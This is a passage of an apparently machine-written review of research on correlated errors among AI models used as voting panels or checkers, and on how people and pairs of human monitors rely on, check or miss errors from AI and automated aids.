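Choosing a checker from a different developer may do little to prevent two models from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from five families judge whether claims were true or false. To compare families, they used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both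 models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The benefit was small because correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families. A committee reads written answers, and pairs of these had a false agreement rate of 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the first type of probe, after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes.

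### Majority votes among models

The nine models on Kohli's panel came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had the same individual accuracies but made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

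All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent models of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel's accuracy fell to 63.1% on pairs where at least one model dissented. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to examine a pair further, though unanimity alone is a poor reason to skip further checks.

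Kohli tried several ways of making the panel more independent, and none worked. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers or the amount of randomness left the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.94, and keeping only the best model from each family reduced it to 1.93. Each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Rephrasing a question may reveal that one model's answer is unstable, but it doesn't make several models err on different questions.

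The Colombian law test had a similar result with a larger panel. A vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, below each of the four best models alone. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models with the same average accuracy had made independent errors, a majority vote would have scored about 98%, so weak members alone don't explain the low score. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often produced a different one.

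| Test | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main sentence test | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second sentence test | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two AI replies | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Stronger models still make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better reply in each of 400 pairs of AI replies. Each model was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

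Hossain and colleagues then added eight other models, five of them small open-weight ones. This raised the number of effective votes to 3.83 but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5%. On a second set of questions, a similar expansion raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.3%. A less similar model is most useful when it is nearly as accurate as those already in the group, which probably explains the difference. The small models averaged 66% on the first set, compared with 92% for the leading three. On the second set, they averaged 65%, compared with 71%.

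### When agreement between models works well

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the best case for consulting several models. The study compared three ways of choosing an answer to each problem. The first two start with 12 solutions written by one model. Self-consistency takes the most common answer among them, while the second method has the model score its own solutions. In the third, four models from different developers each solve the problem once without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer is chosen.

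The four-model panel did best on all seven sets of problems. On 674 olympiad problems, it chose the right answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for self-consistency and 62.2% for self-scoring. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, it scored 56.7%, compared with 36.7% for self-consistency. Its advantage on graduate-level science questions was too small to be statistically reliable. The panel also matched or beat four models trained to check solutions. When Liu had a different model write the solutions, the overall pattern was the same.

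Extra attempts by one model did not make up the difference either. On the competition problems, a majority vote over 32 answers from a single model was right 43.3% of the time, while a majority vote over one answer from each of the four models was right 70.0% of the time. Repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.47 between models from different families. A group member who wants a second opinion is therefore better off asking a different model than asking the same one again.

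These findings are compatible with Kohli's because the two studies compare panels with different baselines. Liu mainly asks whether four models beat one model answering repeatedly, while Kohli asks whether nine models beat the best of the nine. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal, but points out that people seldom know in advance which member is strongest. Both Kohli and Manrique et al. could identify the best model because they had the answer key. Liu's comparison is more realistic for a committee with no records of its assistants' performance.

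The type of question also matters. Liu's models had a higher error correlation than Kohli's, so greater independence can't explain why Liu's panel succeeded. On mathematics problems, models often fail together but give different wrong answers, so the correct answer is still the most common. When all four models agreed on an answer in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, they were right 99.5% of the time. Wrong answers are more likely to coincide when the options are few or a misconception is common. Unanimous panels were right only 76.9% of the time on the graduate-level science questions and 70.2% on a broad test of knowledge. Some of the shared science errors arose because every model applied the same convention, such as giving a result in the textbook's usual unit.

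The committee's question about the pumps is a bad one for a panel in this respect, because every wrong source must give the same wrong answer. A match would be more convincing if each assistant had to calculate something specific, such as how many pumps the supplier can finish each week, and didn't just copy the figure from the same file.

### How far these results apply to a committee

Nearly all of these tests use questions with fixed answers, which makes errors easy to count but may overstate how accurate the models are. Manrique and colleagues also set 737 legal questions that required written answers. No model averaged more than 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with an expert's answer, although the same models had scored between 58% and 91% on multiple choice. Models whose answers seemed more relevant to the question tended to be less correct. A committee that receives a page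 of advice from each of two assistants may find both pages equally persuasive and have no simple way to tell whether they contain the same mistake.

Many of the models are also out of date. Kim and colleagues' collections include models that are several generations old, and Ding's main results concern GPT-4.1. The exact correlations will change, but the newest models that Kelly and colleagues tested, among them GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, still share errors. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three variants combined.

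The answer keys are also open to dispute. In Kohli's main test, people were sometimes almost evenly divided, and a model that sided with a large minority was marked wrong. If several models did so, this counted as a shared error, even though it may only have been a reasonable difference of interpretation. This probably exaggerates the problem, but the nine models were still worth only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Ding also suspects that some of the science questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, and Manrique and colleagues found an option in their own test that gave a percentage as "thirty percent (10%)".

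None of these panels worked with the mixture of prompts and files that members bring to a meeting. Kohli gave every model the same standard prompt, and Manrique and colleagues gave theirs no documents. In a real committee, the error correlation could be lower than in these tests if the members' files differ. It could be close to 1 if two members, like the buyer and the planner, share both a file and a model.

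## Experiments in which people choose between conflicting AI answers

In most experiments on AI advice, a person answers a question alone, sees an answer from one or more AIs, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, because the advisor only recommends and the judge decides. They used it to study human advisors for decades before anyone tried it with AI.

Recording people's answers before they see AI advice lets researchers separate those the advice helped from those it harmed. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The second time, they corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. A comparison of average accuracy would have shown only the net gain of 338. The first diagnoses also show that wrong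 advice can't have caused most of the 46 new errors, because in 33 of those cases the AI had recommended the same right diagnosis that the clinician then abandoned.

The clinicians' first diagnosis conflicted with the AI's in 499 cases, and they accepted the AI's answer in 395 of them. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted the AI's answer and 32% of those where they rejected it. Even the professors, who rejected it most often, were right less than half the time when they did.

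Researchers usually use data from these experiments to measure how often people give up a right answer for wrong advice, or keep a wrong answer despite right advice. Neither rate covers cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong, although a group can lose just as much money in those cases.

*From Tool to Teammate* found no clear sign in a randomized trial with 70 clinicians that giving a diagnosis before seeing the AI's made them cling to their own. The AI system compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. With their usual resources, they averaged 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that used it, so the trial gives no evidence that clinicians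 improved on the AI's own diagnoses.

### A trivia tournament with two AI teammates

The trivia experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* comes closer to the purchasing committee's situation, because teams made the decisions and each team heard from two AIs. In it, 23 experienced players in nine teams played 24 games across two tournaments. Entrants in an open competition had built 16 AI agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Each team picked its two agents knowing them only by nickname.

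The main results come from 1,440 decisions on "bonus" questions. The players first agreed on a guess. They then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation, and settled on a final answer, which counted for points. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team guessed nitrogen. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen, which was right.

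The teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI's answers 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. At least one of the two AIs was right on 77.6% of the questions. Counting the teams' first guesses raises this to 81.2%, so those guesses supplied a right answer that both AIs lacked on only 3.6% of the questions. The teams contributed more by choosing well between the AIs. They also sometimes reached a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had originally given, which is how the final score could exceed 81.2%. The question writers targeted the different weaknesses of people and AIs, so teamwork probably helped more than it would on ordinary questions.

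Disagreement between the AIs made teams more reluctant to change their minds. Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, but 45% when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right. Some teams that didn't switch were already right, so a better measure is how often a team kept a wrong answer when an AI had given the right one. By the paper's count, this happened in 3 of 417 cases when the AIs agreed and in 36 of 581 when they disagreed.

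More than half of those 36 cases happened because one AI backed the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one. Teams in that situation stayed wrong in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Teams that had been confident in their first guess stayed wrong in 17 of 21 cases, and unsure teams in 3 of 10. The numbers are small, but the players seem to have treated an AI that agreed with them as independent confirmation. A purchasing committee that already favours signing a contract would be in the same position if one assistant recommended signing and the other correctly advised against it.

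Overall, the teams missed correct AI help in 3.9% of cases and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Both rates are approximate because the paper's denominators don't quite fit its definitions. For example, it counts 998 chances to miss help, but the teams' first guess was wrong on only about 824 questions.

### Did agreement between the AIs mislead the teams?

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports in its main text that teams were right 100% of the time when they followed agreement between their AIs. It also reports that when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time. These claims can't both be true of the same cases, but the appendix helps resolve the conflict.

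The 100% comes from a selection of 682 decisions in which the team changed its answer and had conflicting answers to choose from, at least one of which was right. In 375 of these decisions, the AIs agreed and the team took their answer. The figure means only that no team in these cases swapped a right answer for a wrong one that both AIs gave. It doesn't measure how often agreeing AIs are right, because the selection leaves out every case in which the team and both AIs were wrong.

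The appendix's breakdown of over-reliance fits the 100% figure but contradicts the claim that wrong agreement between AIs made teams give up right answers. It lists 421 cases in which the AIs agreed, with no over-reliance in any of them. The only overall rate above 10% is 12.9% (8 of 62 cases), for teams whose right answer neither AI supported. The AIs must have given different wrong answers in those eight cases, since no over-reliance occurred when they agreed.

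Errors shared by the AIs could still have hurt teams that didn't start with a right answer. About half the time, teams had no first guess or were unsure of it. In these cases, they took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and 73.4% of the answers they took were right. The paper's two error rates exclude teams that went from no answer to a wrong one, which is where false agreement between AIs would do the most harm.

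In the other 307 selected decisions, the teams had to rely on something other than agreement. One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched the recordings and noted what each team used. The counts below follow from the percentages in the appendix.

| What the team went by | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge of the subject | 231 | 91% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83% |
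| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 11 | 55% |
| No clear basis | 22 | 50% |

The main text gives 52.3% for stated confidence, while the appendix gives 54.5% (6 of 11). Both figures are close to 50%, but 11 decisions are too few to establish that relying on stated confidence works no better than chance. The table also can't show that knowledge caused the better results, because players probably used their knowledge on the questions they understood best and relied on other cues when they didn't understand the question.

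### Panels of one, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba varied the number of AI advisers, which the tournament fixed at two. Their 348 participants worked alone and made 50 yes-or-no predictions each. Depending on the group, they predicted whether an American in 1994 earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple statistical model that classifies a case through a short series of questions. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a written explanation.

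Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers affected people's choices much more than the number of advisers did. The next table shows what participants with three advisers did when most of the advisers disagreed with them.

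| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participant wrong, majority right: switched to the right answer** | | | |
| Panel unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Panel split 2–1 | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| **Participant right, majority wrong: kept the right answer** | | | |
| Panel unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Panel split 2–1 | 60% | 75% | 65% |

On the income task, participants who were correct gave up their answer about four times in five when all three advisers were wrong. A single dissenting adviser made participants far more likely to keep a correct answer, but about half as likely to accept a correct majority's answer. Following unanimous advice still helped on average because it was usually correct. Accuracy after unanimous advice rose on the reoffending and dating tasks and stayed about the same on the income task, where it was already high.

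With five advisers, participants became more accurate after a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split. After 3–2 splits, they also became less confident on two of the three tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. Their explanation has some support from probability theory. If the advisers' errors were independent, a 3–2 majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a 2–1 majority, yet participants did benefit from 2–1 splits. But the advisers were trees built from the same data and probably shared errors, so 3–2 and 2–1 majorities may not have been equally accurate.

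In some three-adviser panels, the researchers also gave the advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. This had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often participants followed the advice.

Decision trees use much simpler reasoning than current language models, and participants couldn't ask them questions. The participants also did the tasks in Japanese and probably knew little about American incomes in 1994, so they had less reason to resist a unanimous panel than a buyer who knows the supplier would. Some still described social pressure, and one wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along."

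### Second opinions and several answers side by side

A second opinion can make people more sceptical without making them more accurate. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw predictions from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20, and some also saw a second opinion.

In the first experiment, with 428 participants, second opinions from other workers made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also less likely to follow it when it was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not change significantly. In the second, with 516 participants, the researchers told some people that the second opinion came from another AI, although it came from the same pool of workers. This label made no significant difference. Two of the four groups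 with second opinions did significantly worse than people who saw only the first AI's advice.

The quality of the second opinions explains some of this disappointing result, and a good second adviser might have helped more. The researchers chose the opinions by how often they matched the AI's, and in the lowest group they matched on only 30% of reviews, or 6 of 20. The AI got five reviews wrong, so someone who agreed with it on only six could be right on at most 11, the five it got wrong and six it got right. The opinions in this group were therefore little better than a coin toss at best, and participants had no way of knowing this.

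Lu and colleagues also didn't ask for a first answer, so their measure of over-reliance includes people who would have been wrong anyway.

In the third experiment, with 336 participants, a control group saw only the AI's prediction, while the others could also request a second opinion. Those who requested at least one followed the AI's wrong predictions less often than comparable people in the control group, without rejecting more of its correct ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This comparison is less reliable than the others because participants chose whether to ask. Still, people in the first two experiments followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when a second opinion would be useful.

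An argument against an AI's prediction can provide dissent without a second adviser. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) showed people such an argument beside the argument for the prediction. They followed wrong predictions less often than people who saw only the supporting argument, without a significant drop in overall accuracy.

People respond less predictably when one model gives several answers. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025) found that showing multiple answers at once did not significantly affect how trustworthy or reliable people considered the system. In interviews and comments, users said they compared the answers and treated consistency as a kind of verification. Some took variation as a sign that the model had broad knowledge. Consistency is a poor check when a model repeatedly makes the same mistake, as the GPT-4.1 models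 often did on Ding's science questions.

People can notice an inconsistency without resolving it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment with an AI assistant whose explanations were sometimes inconsistent. The inconsistency changed participants' confidence and their ratings of the assistant's reasons, but not their accuracy. They were right 67% of the time when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong, whether or not the explanation was consistent.

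### Which cues people use and which ones predict a right answer

People who must choose between AI answers rely heavily on agreement and on explanations that look well supported. Both predict correctness to some degree but can also lead people to give up a right answer. Stated confidence is a poor way to choose between systems. A system's track record is more useful, though people need time and feedback to build one.

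Agreement between models can be informative even when it contradicts a human judgment. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined cases in which two models agreed that a human had mislabeled whether a summary contained invented information. People who reviewed the disputed cases sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. The result comes from a narrow labeling task, and models can still make correlated errors, but it suggests that a group shouldn't dismiss two agreeing AIs just because a colleague disagrees.

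Confidence scores fail as tie-breakers partly because the same score can mean different things from different systems, as 90% did in the tournament. One agent interrupted a question about "a large-headed man" in a multicoloured top hat to answer Willy Wonka with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to silence the agent. Confident wording can also mislead. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on answers with confident phrases 55% to 79% of the time, depending on the language, and that the models sometimes used such phrases when they were wrong.

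Explanations can help people judge whether an AI's answer is right, but people often rely on the wrong features. The tournament researchers measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted right answers and teams' choices. The best predictor of a right answer was whether the explanation showed that the AI had understood the question, as rated by GPT-4o. This feature classified 76% of answers correctly, compared with 59% for assuming that every answer was right. The best predictor of teams' choices was whether the explanation contained quotation marks, which predicted 70% of choices correctly. Only one feature, whether the explanation cited specific clues from the question, ranked high as a predictor of both.

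The length of an AI answer also affects how well people judge it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people accepted 71% to 81% of a model's right answers, depending on length, and did best with medium-length answers. They were much worse at rejecting wrong answers, whatever the length.

A fluent argument is an especially weak guide to the right answer when each side has one. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people considered it. Explanations also don't reliably expose bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model's explanation usually gives evidence for its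 answer and doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached it.

Cited sources should be better, because people can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They rated whether the sources supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they thought that answer was right, and could then revise their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

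The sources were a good cue to whether the AI was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one source supporting the AI's answer, that answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. But apparent support also persuaded physicians when the AI was wrong. Those who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought they saw some.

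The physicians rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they should have trusted the sources less. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of these, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 141. Always following the AI would have given them 30 more right answers, even though they would have been wrong in all 48 cases where their first answer was right. When their first answer was wrong and the AI gave correct advice with supporting sources, they still rejected it in 28 of 121 cases.

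The experiment did not assign support at random, so it can't show that the sources caused physicians to change their answers. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. The physicians also saw real passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, which is more than many users check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or invented, and typically lost that trust once they looked up the references. The committee should therefore open the cited delivery record and check whether it covers the period in question.

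The tournament provides the best evidence that people can learn from track records. The players began with no information about the agents, and when the two AIs disagreed, the players picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% of the time by the end. They also tended to choose better agents as teammates. At the in-person event, the correlation between an agent's popularity and its points was 0.76. Learning may not explain the whole improvement, since each game had a different theme and the later rounds were knockout games, which weaker teams may not have reached.

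Teams could also silence an AI during the part of the game when it could answer without asking them. The researchers estimated that this gained points for eight of the nine teams. Those eight captured 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But they silenced an agent too late in 73% of cases, often after it had lost them points, and too early in another 18%, by about ten questions on average.

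These players saw dozens of answers in an afternoon and quickly found out whether an answer had scored. The purchasing committee may wait months to learn whether the pumps arrived on time, and by then few members will remember which assistant gave which answer.

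## Experiments on whether a second person catches automation errors

A company might count on the engineer and the chair of the purchasing committee, who have not used AI, to catch the mistakes of colleagues who have. Psychologists began testing that expectation in the 1990s, when computers were taking over navigation and fault detection in cockpits. The machines in these experiments were much simpler than today's assistants, so researchers could easily count how many errors people missed alone and in pairs.

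### What an automated aid does to one person

*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a NASA-funded project, describes a computer task that imitates part of a pilot's work. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid displayed short messages about when and how to respond. The experimenters warned participants that the aid sometimes failed but said that the map and gauges were always accurate, so they could check any message by glancing at another part of the screen.

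In one experiment, 80 students each handled 100 events, half of them with the aid and half without. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

| Events | Number | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the others. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would do more harm than good if people relied on it just as much.

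Skitka reports in the discussion that students with the aid caught 65% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. The 65% should probably be 59%, because students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, and only that average fits the overall scores. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, although the map or a gauge contradicted every one.

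On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, but knowing in general that the aid could be wrong did not get most people to look at the gauges.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who used a recent AI assistant to review legal documents. They checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a party who had not responded. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than the wrong ones hurt.

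### Adding a second crew member

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether a partner would catch what one person missed. Of the 144 students in the experiment, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. Over four simulated flights, the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

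The pairs did not make reliably fewer errors of either kind than the individuals. Across the experiment, participants made an average of 1.85 out of six possible omission errors and 3.25 out of six possible commission errors.

An average of 1.85 omission errors means people missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two partners each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, and the pair would average about 0.6 omission errors. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but perhaps not a small one. The multiplication problems may explain part of the disappointing result because they kept the co-pilot from watching the screen all the time, although a colleague on a committee also has other work to do.

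### Telling people to verify

The same experiment tested whether prompts and training would reduce these errors. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive from the aid, which made no significant difference to either kind of error. Each crew also received one of three kinds of training beforehand.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
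| Told that they must check them | 3.31 |
| Told about omission and commission errors, and that they must check | 2.59 |

Ordering people to check had no reliable effect. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors by about a third, but crews with that training still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives, and they made as many omission errors as everyone else.

A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong directive gives people something to check, whereas an event the aid misses does not. A rule requiring the purchasing committee to verify the assistant's answers would therefore do little to catch risks the assistant leaves out.

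Skitka also asked whether people who follow a wrong directive dismiss the contrary evidence or never look at it. In a further study, 70 students imagined flying a plane after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, knowing each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a whole had no preference for the computer, although many individuals leaned toward the computer or the gauges.

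Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight task came mainly from a failure to check. An imaginary emergency on paper puts less pressure on people than a real one, but the result suggests that a second person can help by reading the gauge aloud, so that the group can sensibly weigh any conflict with the automated messages. A second person who only watches the same messages may add nothing.

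### Professional pilots and accountability

The students had only a few minutes' practice, so their errors might reflect inexperience. However, Skitka reports that a parallel NASA simulation also found automation bias among pilots in two-person crews. This suggests that experience and a partner do not eliminate these errors, but the simulation can't show whether the partner reduced them because no pilots flew alone.

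An organization might try to solve the problem by making someone answerable for checking. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested accountability in a 1998 study of pilots who flew aircraft with computerized displays. Assigning accountability to the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers analysed the results afterwards, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

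The later analysis does not show that feeling accountable caused the better performance. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. A company that makes one committee member responsible for AI-generated claims can therefore expect little from that alone.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots sometimes remembered seeing expected cues that had not been there. A colleague who says "I checked" may therefore believe it and be wrong. The chair would learn more by asking what the delivery record showed for November, because a member who had looked would know that the record ended in October.

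### Why two people may check less than one

Skitka's crew experiment counted errors but did not record who looked at what. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin recorded this by hiding the information needed for a check until the participant clicked on it. They were looking for social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people supervise an automated system in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. The system made 144 decisions. People who believed they alone were responsible fully checked 112 of them on average. People who believed a partner was checking the same decisions, and that only the team's result counted, checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If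 each partner had checked as many decisions as a person working alone, and they had chosen independently which ones to check, they would have covered about 137.

The automated system never made a mistake, so everyone had the same reason to stop checking. But people with partners checked less over time, while those working alone checked slightly more, so trust in the machine can't explain the whole difference. The shared condition had only 18 people, however, and the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for pairs.

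The paper also cites a calculation by Sagan that assumes each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. Having all five members of a committee read a claim may therefore not be safer than having two read it.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored automation for failures. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

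The Berlin result is more encouraging than the result for assigned accountability among pilots. The tasks and participants differ too much to say why, but professional pilots whose performance is being studied may already feel watched, in which case telling them they are accountable would add little. The Berlin result is a reason for a committee to record what each member checked, so that each person's work is visible.

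People can also rely on the machine itself as a partner. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

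The two groups had spent equally long on the boards, uncovered almost the whole surface of each, and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a record of who opened the delivery file, and for how long, would not show whether anyone had read it critically.

The experiment can't distinguish social loafing from ordinary trust in a robot that had just marked 72 defects without missing any. It also doesn't show that the students would have done better without the robot. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, while students working alone found only about 80%.

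### When pairs do better

Counting on others does not always cancel the benefit of a second person. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had sixty participants search images resembling mammograms for a rare target, the letter E. Some worked alone, while others believed they were in a two-person team whose members could not see each other's marks. The team members searched as long as the people working alone. One person found 40% of the targets, and a pair found 71%, somewhat more than the 64% expected from two independent solo searchers.

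In another experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspector could see marks from a partner who seemed highly reliable. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.9. In the last quarter, the researchers removed the marks, as if the partner had become tired, and left nine targets to find. Second inspectors found 3.1 of them and people working alone found 3.2, so seeing the earlier marks did not make second inspectors significantly worse. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, a pair found 6.1 of the nine.

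The difficulty of the task probably explains some of the contrast with the chemical plant. A person who finds only 40% of the targets leaves many for a partner to find, and the partner can tell that the work is needed. This explanation fits an earlier document-checking experiment that Cymek summarizes, in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors only when the first reader was highly reliable.

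Workload may matter too, because participants in the chemical plant had other tasks competing for their attention. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in a later pair of chemical-plant experiments by Cymek and Manzey, people who also had several tasks at once did not reduce their effort when their partner's ratings were hidden. Second checkers who could see a reliable partner's ratings reduced their effort substantially, but even those pairs found more defects than people working alone.

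Cymek's scoring also helped the pairs. A target counted as found if either person marked it, so neither had to convince the other. In Skitka's crews, a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to tell the pilot, who then had to act. A committee works more like the crew, since an engineer who spots the flaw in the buyer's answer still has to persuade the others. Counting every mark also led to more false alarms, an average of 3.0 for pairs in the first image experiment compared with 1.6 for one person. A purchasing committee that halted a contract at every objection would likewise lose some good suppliers.

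Pairs seem to check more accurately when they work separately than when they work together. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) asked 198 people in pairs to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked collaboratively. The study compared two ways of using a pair, so it doesn't show how much either improved on one person.

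### What carries over to language models

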